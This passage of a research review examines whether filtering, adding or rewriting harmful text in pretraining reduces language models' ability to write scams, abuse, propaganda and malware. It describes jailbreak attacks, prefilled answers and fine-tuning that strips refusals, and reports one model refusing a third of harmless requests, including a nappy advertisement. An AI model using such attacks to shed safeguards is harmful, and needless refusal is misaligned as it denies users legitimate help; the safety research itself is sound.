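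The evidence is less favourable for concepts that models learned in training. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, including analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then recognised that they didn't.

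What a model learns can also depend on the order in which its training text states a fact. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) cites a study by Berglund and colleagues in which models that learned "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model trained on many warnings of the form "a message like this is a scam" might therefore be better at labelling scams than at writing them on request.

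These failures would not protect people much. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed at least once in two independent tries 84% of the time, and the person asking can check which try worked. The seven models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Descriptions probably give a fluent model a crude ability to write most harmful texts, while examples and feedback would do more to improve that ability.

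### When the two abilities come apart

Good judges of writing are often poor writers, and Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They showed models a list of 15 words and either asked about one word at a time or asked for all the words that fitted a rule. From the smallest model in one family to the largest, the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48 but stayed lower. In a separate experiment, models that judged computer programs fairly well wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs.

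However, these tasks demanded a complete and accurate set, while a fraudster needs only one message that works. The gap between judging and listing was also much smaller when a model could reason before answering. For GPT-5.1, reasoning cut the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 where a short rule existed. It helped less with writing tests for programs, where the model had to work out the requirements from prose and examples.

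Models can also write good text without reliably understanding it. West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. On ten of them, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right answer from several options. GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the wrong options were obvious, but only 19% of the time when they were subtle. It also wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

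West and colleagues suggest that this happens because training directly rewards a model for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. They compare models with people, who usually understand what they can write, so their claim doesn't mean that the models were better at writing than at recognising in absolute terms. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also very old now.

*GuessBench* (2025), a newer test, did find an absolute difference, though with images. Gemini-2.0-Flash produced a suitable picture of a structure from the building game Minecraft 80% of the time but identified players' own structures only 40% of the time. The comparison favours production, because the model could depict an object any way it chose but had to recognise whatever a player had built. Scams have the same imbalance, because a writer can use the easiest scam that works, while a model that protects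 people has to recognise all of them.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune software and explain their choices. In the task that gave them little information about what determined the outcome, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the task that gave them more, the gap reversed, and explanations did better by 30 points. The 95% confidence interval for this 61-point swing runs from 33 to 91, and it is hard to know from only two tasks how general the pattern is. It may apply to persuasion, because a model writing to a stranger has very little information about what makes that person believe a message.

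The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another example of this, in which Susie smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she absent-mindedly taps on her cigarette packet. Most people would say that Susie doesn't know how to annoy Joe, even though she does annoy him. Similarly, an effective scam does as much damage whether or not the model that wrote it can explain why it works. A model that doesn't understand scams may therefore still be able to write them, and removing its understanding could leave it harmful and less useful.

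### Five kinds of text

The arguments don't apply equally to all five kinds of harmful text. These grades are judgements rather than measurements.

| Text | No missing ability | Writer plus recogniser | Close to harmless text | Learnable from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Scam script | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Propaganda article | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
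| Harassment message | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Malicious code | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

The ability to write phishing emails is the hardest to separate from ordinary writing ability. The emails are short, plenty of public advice describes what they contain, and a model that can write office email has nearly everything it needs to produce them. Scam scripts are similar, except that a long conversation leaves more room for mistakes. A recogniser can detect the scammer's demand for money much more easily than the friendly stage before it.

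Writing a propaganda article takes the skills of a journalist or columnist, which developers want a model to have. A recogniser can detect a slant, but it can't always determine from the text whether the central claim is false. Descriptions of techniques help less with propaganda than with scams, because a persuasive article also depends on current events and on what its audience already believes.

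Openly abusive messages are the easiest to detect because they contain explicit insults and threats. They also differ most from ordinary correspondence, so it may be easier to train a model that recognises abuse but rarely writes it. Such training wouldn't help much with a message that looks innocent to everyone except its target, such as one that mentions where her children go to school.

Malicious code depends more on skill than the other texts do, because a single mistake can stop it from working. A model may understand a type of attack and still fail to write a program that carries it out. But an attacker has an unusually good way to test code, which is to run each draft on his own machine, and this removes the main weakness of the Bayes argument. He may need only a few drafts to get a standard password stealer. Working drafts may be extremely rare for code that exploits an unknown flaw,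 but a program can do the checking, so he can try far more drafts than anyone could read.

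## What happens when harmful text is left out of training, or more of it is added?

Removing harmful text from the training data is the simplest way to try to stop a model from writing it. This should do little to prevent phishing, because a phishing email can be almost identical to a genuine notice, but more to prevent open abuse, which differs most from everyday writing. Most experiments have studied abuse, because software can score it easily. Researchers call it toxicity, which usually means rude or disrespectful language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

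### Filtering out toxic text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained the same model on filtered versions of C4. The Perspective API, an automatic scorer, scored each page from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic, and the researchers removed every page above a threshold.

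In the generation test, each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings taken from web text. The last two columns give the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Pages removed | Pages kept | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
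| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

These figures understate the filter's effect, because each model had 25 tries. If all the toxic openings were equally risky, a fall from 87% to 41% would mean the chance of a toxic result on a single try fell from about 8% to about 2%. The scorer also made more mistakes on the filtered models. When people read the continuations it rated very likely toxic, they judged most of those from the strongly filtered models harmless. Almost a third of the strictest model's high-scoring continuations contained the word "gay".

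Filtering also weakened understanding, though by less. A linear classifier that used the model's activations to detect toxicity had an F1 score of 0.78 without filtering and 0.73 with the strictest filter. The strictly filtered model was also worse at predicting toxic text. Its loss per token was higher than the unfiltered model's by 0.17 on the least toxic pages and by 0.9 on the most toxic ones, so it typically gave each token on the most toxic pages about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. Having less text to learn from doesn't explain this, because a model less than a third of the size, trained on all of C4, was worse than the filtered model at predicting ordinary pages but much better at predicting toxic ones.

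The filter also removed a lot of harmless text by and about minorities, because toxicity scorers tend to overrate its toxicity. The filtered models became worse at predicting African American English and text about women and several ethnic minorities. A model meant to help people who receive abuse would need to know this language well.

Welbl and colleagues reduced toxic output more by screening what the model wrote than by filtering its training data. They had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the one that a separate classifier rated least toxic. With this check, 31% of toxic openings produced at least one toxic result in 25, compared with 41% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The unfiltered model also kept everything it had learned about abuse. However, anyone who downloads a model can skip the classifier check.

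Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on data selected in different ways. They found that models trained on data with stronger toxicity filters generated less toxic text, but were worse at identifying toxicity and scored lower on questions unrelated to it.

| Text removed from C4 | Pages kept | Change in question-answering score |
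|---|---|---|
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Some of this loss probably came from having less data. But that doesn't easily explain the first row of the table, where removing the least toxic 8% of pages improved the score. The model trained on the remaining pages was also the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset tested.

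Another experiment removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of training text from 22 sources. The table gives the results for five groups of sources.

| Source removed | Share of the data | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Selected web pages | 7% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| General web crawl | 27% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| Social media | 1% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
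| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.4% | +4.2% |

Books and web pages contain the most toxic text in the Pile, and removing them weakened models' ability to identify toxic text and to generate it. The losses in identification were small, partly because the researchers trained every model on labelled examples of toxicity before testing it. The generation figures are less reliable, because about two-thirds of the fall from removing books comes from a single test on which the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

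Longpre and colleagues filtered training data for quality by removing pages that looked unlike books and Wikipedia. Their models became better at identifying toxic text but also produced more of it. The researchers suggest keeping toxic text in pretraining so that models learn to recognise it, and preventing them from writing it after pretraining.

### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean text from the C4 dataset plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. Because the amount of clean text was fixed, a shortage of it could not explain any differences between the versions.

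Li and colleagues expect this to help because of how models store concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than it has numbers in its activations, so it stores them as directions that partly overlap. If *v* and *u* are the directions of two concepts, each of length 1, the absolute value of their dot product, |*v*·*u*|, measures the overlap. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept.

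They first trained a toy model that had to store 12 features in four dimensions. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in so small a space, and even the best arrangement leaves some pair with an overlap of at least

√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

In practice, most features had an entanglement of about 0.8. A feature that appeared rarely in the training data was more entangled, but its entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. They reasoned that a model trained on clean text might likewise store toxicity mixed up with unrelated concepts.

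Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. The researchers used 8,960 short texts that people had labelled as toxic or not to train a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On average, the probes were slightly more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none, by about one percentage point. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model, compared with about six in the clean one.

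Without any intervention, the models trained on 4chan posts wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues then used steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activations away from the toxicity direction. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model.

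| Steering | 4chan data | Toxicity after openings about minorities | Toxicity after general web openings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

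A clearer representation should make toxicity easier to suppress because pushing on it disturbs less of everything else. Suppose steering subtracts an amount α of the toxicity direction *v* from the activations *h*. The reading for another concept with direction *u* then becomes

(*h* − α*v*)·*u* = *h*·*u* − α(*v*·*u*).

Reducing toxicity by α shifts the other concept by α times the overlap. If the overlap is 0.8, reducing toxicity by 10 shifts the other concept by 8. If the overlap is 0.2, the shift is only 2, so a developer can reduce toxicity much further before the writing gets worse.

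However, the losses in the table don't fully fit this explanation. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model about twice as much as the clean one, although a less entangled concept should have meant less damage. The same setting may amount to a bigger push in a model where toxicity is more prominent, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model. The 4chan model was then far less toxic after openings about minorities (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic after general web openings (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit is clearest with weak steering, where the 4chan model did better on both tests at almost the same loss.

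The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data, and the best share would probably be different for a larger model. The benefit also depended on the method used to train the model afterwards. The 10% model started out more toxic than the clean one, but after ordinary training on example conversations it was only slightly less toxic than the clean one. The gap was much larger after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The 10% model then had a toxicity score of 13.0 when given openings from general web text, compared with 29.7 for the clean model.

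### Is the abuse also easier to call up?

In principle, adding α*v* to the activations instead of subtracting it would make a model more toxic, and a cleaner toxicity direction should let someone do this with less damage to the writing. Li and colleagues steered only away from toxicity, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be.

The 4chan data didn't make the model noticeably easier to attack in a test where an automated method searched for strings of text that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The gap with steering is only 15 requests and could be due to chance.

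This attacker could change only the prompt. Someone who downloads the model can turn off or reverse the steering, leaving a model trained on a great deal of abusive text. Adding toxic text therefore makes more sense for a model that a company runs on its own servers. But the clean model would not have hindered this person much either, since it complied with most of the requests without steering.

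It is also unclear how well a steered model can detect or explain abuse. Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they added 4chan posts, but they measured it in unsteered models. Steering that suppresses toxic writing might also interfere with a model's ability to explain why a message is threatening. A company could switch steering off for such questions, but it would have to decide which questions qualify.

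### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked much better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on biology documents. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas training on a little school mathematics undid many of the refusals in Maini and colleagues' model.

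O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models from that earlier project, which had removed many kinds of harmful text. Those models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting further training, and prompts containing examples of compliance could get them to comply. Maini and colleagues themselves had found that training only on the safest text raised the attack success rate.

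O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for the difference, based on a distinction between knowledge and propensities. In their account, scientific facts are precise and a model learns each one from a few documents, so removing those documents can leave a lasting gap. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge. For propensities like these, they think Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues may be right that a model has to understand a harmful behaviour to avoid it.

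Filtering is likely to work less well when many documents teach the same skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 99% of what it should. If 1,000 documents describe a certain laboratory technique, ten remain, and a model may learn very little from them. If 100,000 documents are scams, 1,000 remain, along with hundreds of millions of letters, advertisements and stories that teach a model to sound friendly or urgent. Even a perfect scam filter would leave that ordinary text, which provides most of the relevant training.

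Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure success. A biology question has one right answer, so a model with only vague knowledge of the subject fails it. In tests of harmful requests, the judge may count a reply as compliance even if it would be useless to a criminal. If researchers measured whether a filtered model's scams fooled anyone, filtering might look more effective. The experiments also differed in model size and training data.

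The filtered biology models had another weakness, which would be worse for persuasive text. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A phisher can likewise paste in an email for the model to imitate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers may find it hard to collect good data for restoring dangerous knowledge. Their biology dataset was part of a project that cost over $200,000. Examples of phishing are much easier to find, because people regularly receive them as spam.

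### Where the five kinds fall

If the hypothesis is right, filtering should work best on texts that depend on precise knowledge found in few places. How well each of the five kinds of text fits that description is a judgement, since nobody has run the biology experiment on all of them.

| Text | Precise knowledge needed | Where else a model can learn to write it | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
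| Harassment message | Almost none | Fiction, arguments | Less unprompted abuse, little change on request |
| Phishing email | Very little | Office email | Very little |
| Propaganda article | Some, mostly about current events | News, opinion columns | Very little |
| Scam script | Some, about what victims believe | Sales talk, friendly chat, fraud warnings | Cruder scripts |
| Malicious code | From very little to a great deal | Ordinary programming | Depends on the program |

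Of the five harms, harassment is the closest to a pure propensity, and it is the only one the toxicity experiments tested at all directly. Those experiments suggest that filtering can greatly reduce the abuse a model produces by accident. They are weaker evidence about abuse that users request, because a user who asks for a threatening message has already supplied the intention, and often the target's name and personal details.

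Personalised phishing and propaganda use precise facts, but these usually reach the model through the prompt. Czybik and colleagues' program found each employee's details on the web, and the operators of DC Weekly gave GPT-3 existing articles to rewrite. The pretraining data did not contain the employee's latest project or that morning's news, so removing documents from it would not have kept those facts from the model.

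Scams depend a little more on expertise. Filtering the training data could remove some of it, such as knowledge of which excuses for a delayed payment victims tend to accept, but the syndicates that Gressel and colleagues studied could supply it again by pasting their playbooks into a prompt.

### Malicious code as a test of the hypothesis

Malicious code lies between these texts and biology. Some attacks depend on obscure facts about a particular system, but most of what a malware author needs to know is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

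In October 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, reported a relevant experiment. It was about to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that anyone could download and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company first reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training. It traced the improvement to security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

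The company then compared the public version with one trained on all the data. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to write an attack that could run any code on the target. With three attempts per task, the version trained on all the data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the public version on 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 succeeded on only about 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

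Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to about 43%. An attacker can make up for that reduction by letting the model try a few more times.

Removing the data also undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The version with all the data scored 57 points higher than K3, and 48 of those points remained. K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task, and the most likely explanation is that general coding practice made it better at attacks too. Writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does in unusual cases and fixing one's own mistakes, all of which a model learns from harmless programming.

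This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem, because K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3 and so kept whatever security knowledge that model picked up in pretraining. Moonshot's result can't show what would happen if a developer removed security text from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their documents. The extra coding practice may have taught K3.1 Pro new skills, or how to use facts that K3 had already learned.

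The test also gave models the source code and a hint, from which they can often work out the flaw for themselves, just as the filtered biology models could answer a question when given the passage. Removing security data might matter more for attacks where the model has no source code to study and has to recall an obscure technique.

According to Maier, Moonshot only wanted to avoid making its public weights more dangerous than anything already available, and it says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as people who check old code that rarely gets a security review. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws as attackers do, so a filter that removed much more of it would probably have hurt them more too.

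Outside tests would help show how much the removal achieved. NIST, the American standards agency, tested the earlier K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for cyberattacks in June 2026. K3 scored 33% on Moonshot's tests, but those used different tasks, so the similarity is a coincidence. Running ExploitBench on both versions of K3.1 Pro would show whether the gap between them holds on tasks Moonshot didn't choose.

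A tougher test would be to train the public weights on security tasks and see how quickly the missing skill came back. Moonshot removed material from the later stages of training, which are the easiest for someone with the weights to repeat. An attacker would find suitable data far more easily than someone trying to restore knowledge of biological weapons, because public databases describe thousands of known security flaws, often with working examples.

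## Does rewriting harmful text as explanation stop a model from writing it?

Filtering a scam out of the training data also removes anything a model could have learned from it about scams. Rewriting the scam as an explanation is meant to keep that knowledge while removing the scam text itself. Maini and colleagues tried this with about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web pages. They also used pretraining, and not only later training, to teach their model to refuse harmful requests.

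### From web page to lesson

Two programs scored each page from 0 to 5 to find the harmful ones. One was a language model with a written list of criteria, and the other was a smaller classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. The higher of the two scores determined what happened to the page.

| Score | What the criteria describe | What happened to the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept |
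| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of crime | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremism, detailed references to illegal activity | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

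A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote each page using one of several instructions chosen at random, such as to write a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child, usually for pupils of about 11 to 14. The model also had to keep all the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. In one example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism.

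The first versions of the instructions produced text that left out important details, so the team revised them until the rewrites kept more. Keeping details makes sense for history, because details about a lynching don't help anyone carry one out, but details about how a scam works might help someone run one.

The worst pages were rewritten as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A model then turned these conversations into articles about the ethical principle involved. After two rewrites, the articles probably keep few details of the original pages. An article based on a scam could explain that deceiving people is wrong without describing how the scam works.

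The scoring criteria mostly concern offensive language and sensitive topics, so they are poorly suited to fraud. A polite phishing email could score 0 and stay in the training data unchanged, unless the scorer detects the fraud. The two programs together also missed about a quarter of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher.

### A fake bank notice

Suppose the scorer does flag a fake notice from a bank, and a model rewrites it as a lesson for teenagers. The lesson would probably treat the parts of the notice like this:

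| Part of the notice | In the lesson |
|---|---|
| Pretext: a problem with the reader's account | Kept, as a story fraudsters often use |
| Urgency: a deadline and a penalty for missing it | Kept, as a warning sign |
| Requested action: follow a link and log in | Kept, as something never to do |
| Why people fall for it: worry, haste, trust in the bank | Kept, and stated openly for the first time |
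| Wording and layout | Dropped |

The original notice exploits the reader's worry without explaining the tactic, so in one respect the lesson teaches more about the scam than the notice does.

A fluent model probably doesn't need the omitted part, because it can learn the same tone and layout from genuine bank notices, and the person asking can supply the pretext.

An experiment with made-up drugs gives some evidence for this. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote training text that linked the drugs to made-up effects, some of them dangerous. They treated a sentence as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that causes it, since that is what a poisoner would ask for. Sentences that started from a drug and gave its effect were acceptable, even when they warned of a dangerous one.

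They trained several versions of a very small model on this text and taught all of them to refuse harmful questions. Then they attacked the models in two ways. In one, they wrote the first word of the model's answer, which makes a refusal less likely. In the other, they trained the model further on harmless questions of the form "what causes this effect?". An attack succeeded only if the model named a correct drug, so the test measured both whether the model refused and whether it could answer correctly.

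| Training text | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of dangerous effects removed | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The first model's training data had no sentences that went from a dangerous effect to a drug. But it had warnings that went from a drug to a dangerous effect, and many examples that went from a harmless effect to a drug, so the model could combine the two. A language model trained on scam warnings and many ordinary letters is in a similar position with fraud. This also weakens the hope that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can't work backwards from B to A, since it may learn to do so from harmless examples.

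Rewriting worked less well than removal, presumably because a rewritten sentence still connected the drug with its effect. Removing every mention of danger worked, but it lowered the score on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. A developer who removed every warning about fraud would similarly get a model that couldn't help someone check a suspicious message.

The analogy is limited because naming a drug takes one fact, while writing a persuasive email takes skill as well as facts. The model also had only 135 million parameters. Still, the experiment shows that rewriting harmful text as a warning can leave the harmful ability in place.

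### What the rewritten text achieved

Maini and colleagues used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and real web text. Their "raw" data consisted largely of educational web pages along with code and mathematics, so it was already fairly clean and probably contained few scams. Every model received the same post-training, including examples of refusals, and then a little training on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

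| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Training on only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than training on raw data did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding harmful pages rewritten as explanations brought the attack success rate below that of the model trained on raw data, but only by about five percentage points, or roughly one in eight of the attacks that would have succeeded.

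The paper describes the moral lessons as bringing the largest gain, but they account for the smallest of the three reductions. The model with the lowest rate in the table had the rewritten pages and refusals as well as the moral lessons. Nobody tested the moral lessons on their own, so it is hard to know what they would achieve without the other additions.

The refusals are the least informative part of the experiment, because they train the model to do almost exactly what scores well on the test. They show that refusal training is harder to undo when it happens during pretraining, but they don't show that a model writes fewer scams because it understands scams. A warning tag from the same project lowered the rate further, to about 8%.

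Maini and colleagues also tested the base models, before any post-training. They gave each model the beginning of a harmful text and counted how often it continued in a harmful way. The model trained on raw data did so 44% of the time, and the one with safety pretraining 11%. This large difference may be partly because the second model read many refusals and moral lessons in training and learned that a warning often follows a harmful opening.

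After post-training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, but they differed again after further training on mathematics. Safety pretraining may therefore matter most to a company that lets customers train its model for ordinary purposes, since they could accidentally weaken its refusals.

The researchers conclude that their methods helped the model understand why a request is unsafe, but they didn't test this directly. They measured compliance, and they tested general knowledge with standard exam-style questions. The average score on those questions stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% whatever the pretraining data. None of these tests measured whether a model could spot a scam or explain how one works.

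The refusals cover requests for fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation, among other harms, but Maini and colleagues report only overall attack success rates, not a rate for each kind of harm. A fall from 38.8% to 20.0% could mean that the model became much less likely to write threats but no less likely to write phishing emails, or the reverse. The first seems more likely, because abusive requests are easier to recognise.

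### When the lessons should start

The order in which a model sees different kinds of text might matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues used the same rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons but varied when they introduced them. Over 600 billion tokens of pretraining, one model got this material from the beginning, others got it after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one never got it. Each model trained only on safe pages until the material was introduced.

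The base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four. Those that started the lessons after 20% or 60% of the tokens were the safest, and the pattern was similar after post-training. Once the models had also been trained on school mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best results. These findings apply to ordinary text generation. With a special method that uses the warning tag to choose safer text, starting the lessons at the beginning was generally best.

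Sam and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can learn much from the lessons. A model that starts the lessons earlier also trains on more of them in total, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because the models with the most lessons weren't the safest.

The result for safe-only training agrees with the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% in the original experiment, but Sam and colleagues compared the safe-only model with models that had the lessons, not with one trained on raw data. Their result therefore shows that the lessons work better than removing harmful text. Only the original five-point difference suggests that removing the text is worse than leaving it in, and a difference of that size between two training runs could be partly due to chance.

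They also used linear probes to test whether the models' activations separated safe pages from harmful ones. The separation was clearer the earlier the lessons started, especially when the data included the warning tag. But the model with the clearest separation wasn't the one that wrote the least harmful text. Distinguishing harmful text better doesn't seem to automatically make a model write less of it, at least when it generates text in the ordinary way.

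How much factual knowledge the rewritten pages preserved is less clear. Models with lessons from the beginning answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the safe-only model, which would fit with rewriting keeping facts that filtering loses. But in Maini and colleagues' experiment, adding rewritten pages to the safest data slightly lowered the trivia score, from 34.6% to 33.0%.

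### What counts as success

The figures above come from a judge that answers yes or no. Its instructions are to ignore vague or very short replies, and to count a malware request as successful only if the reply contains code. But the judge doesn't run the code, and it can't determine whether a phishing email would fool anyone.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asked an ordinary small model for a blog post arguing that the world would be better if everyone over fifty were killed. The model instead argued for a "global gerontocracy", or rule by old people. The post would persuade nobody, but it counts as harmful because the model tried to write what the person wanted.

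The attack success rate therefore mostly measures how often a model complies. A model trained on rewritten pages might also write worse scams when it does comply, but equally good ones seem more likely because its general ability didn't fall. To find out, researchers could train away both models' refusals and have each write phishing emails for a company's own security training, as Czybik and colleagues did at the German university. If employees clicked on both models' emails equally often, rewriting would have changed only how often the model complies. But the test would need larger models, since one with 1.7 billion parameters may write poor emails however it is trained.

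A model can also produce little harmful text because it refuses too much. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM, the finished model from Maini and colleagues' project, refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while their own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from its post-training and from a general tendency to refuse.

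Maini and colleagues found no such drawback in their own test of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The choice of requests probably matters. When Li, Tang and colleagues asked SafeLM for an advertisement for nappies, it replied that it couldn't help with advertisements or anything else that promotes products. A model that won't write any persuasive text is unlikely to write a scam, but it also refuses a lot of legitimate work.

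### Training that aims to undo the lessons

Training on school mathematics weakens a model's refusals by accident, but someone who downloads a model can also weaken them deliberately by training it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. O'Brien and colleagues did this to two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They used 3,900 examples, then tested the models on 250 other requests. A judge considered both whether each model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

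The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. The training lasted about 1,200 steps, whereas the same researchers' filtered biology models remained resistant for 10,000. A method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful requests protected much better than filtering.

These tests may provide little evidence about rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues describe the second model only as filtered, so it may not have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Both models were also small, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same.

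Li, Tang and colleagues trained SafeLM on a few hundred harmful examples, after which it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, as did a model with conventional training. Their judge counted any sign of willingness as compliance, a looser standard than Maini and colleagues used, which would have raised both figures. Even so, the rewritten text and refusals don't appear to have protected SafeLM much from someone who wanted to remove its restraint.

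### Comments instead of rewrites

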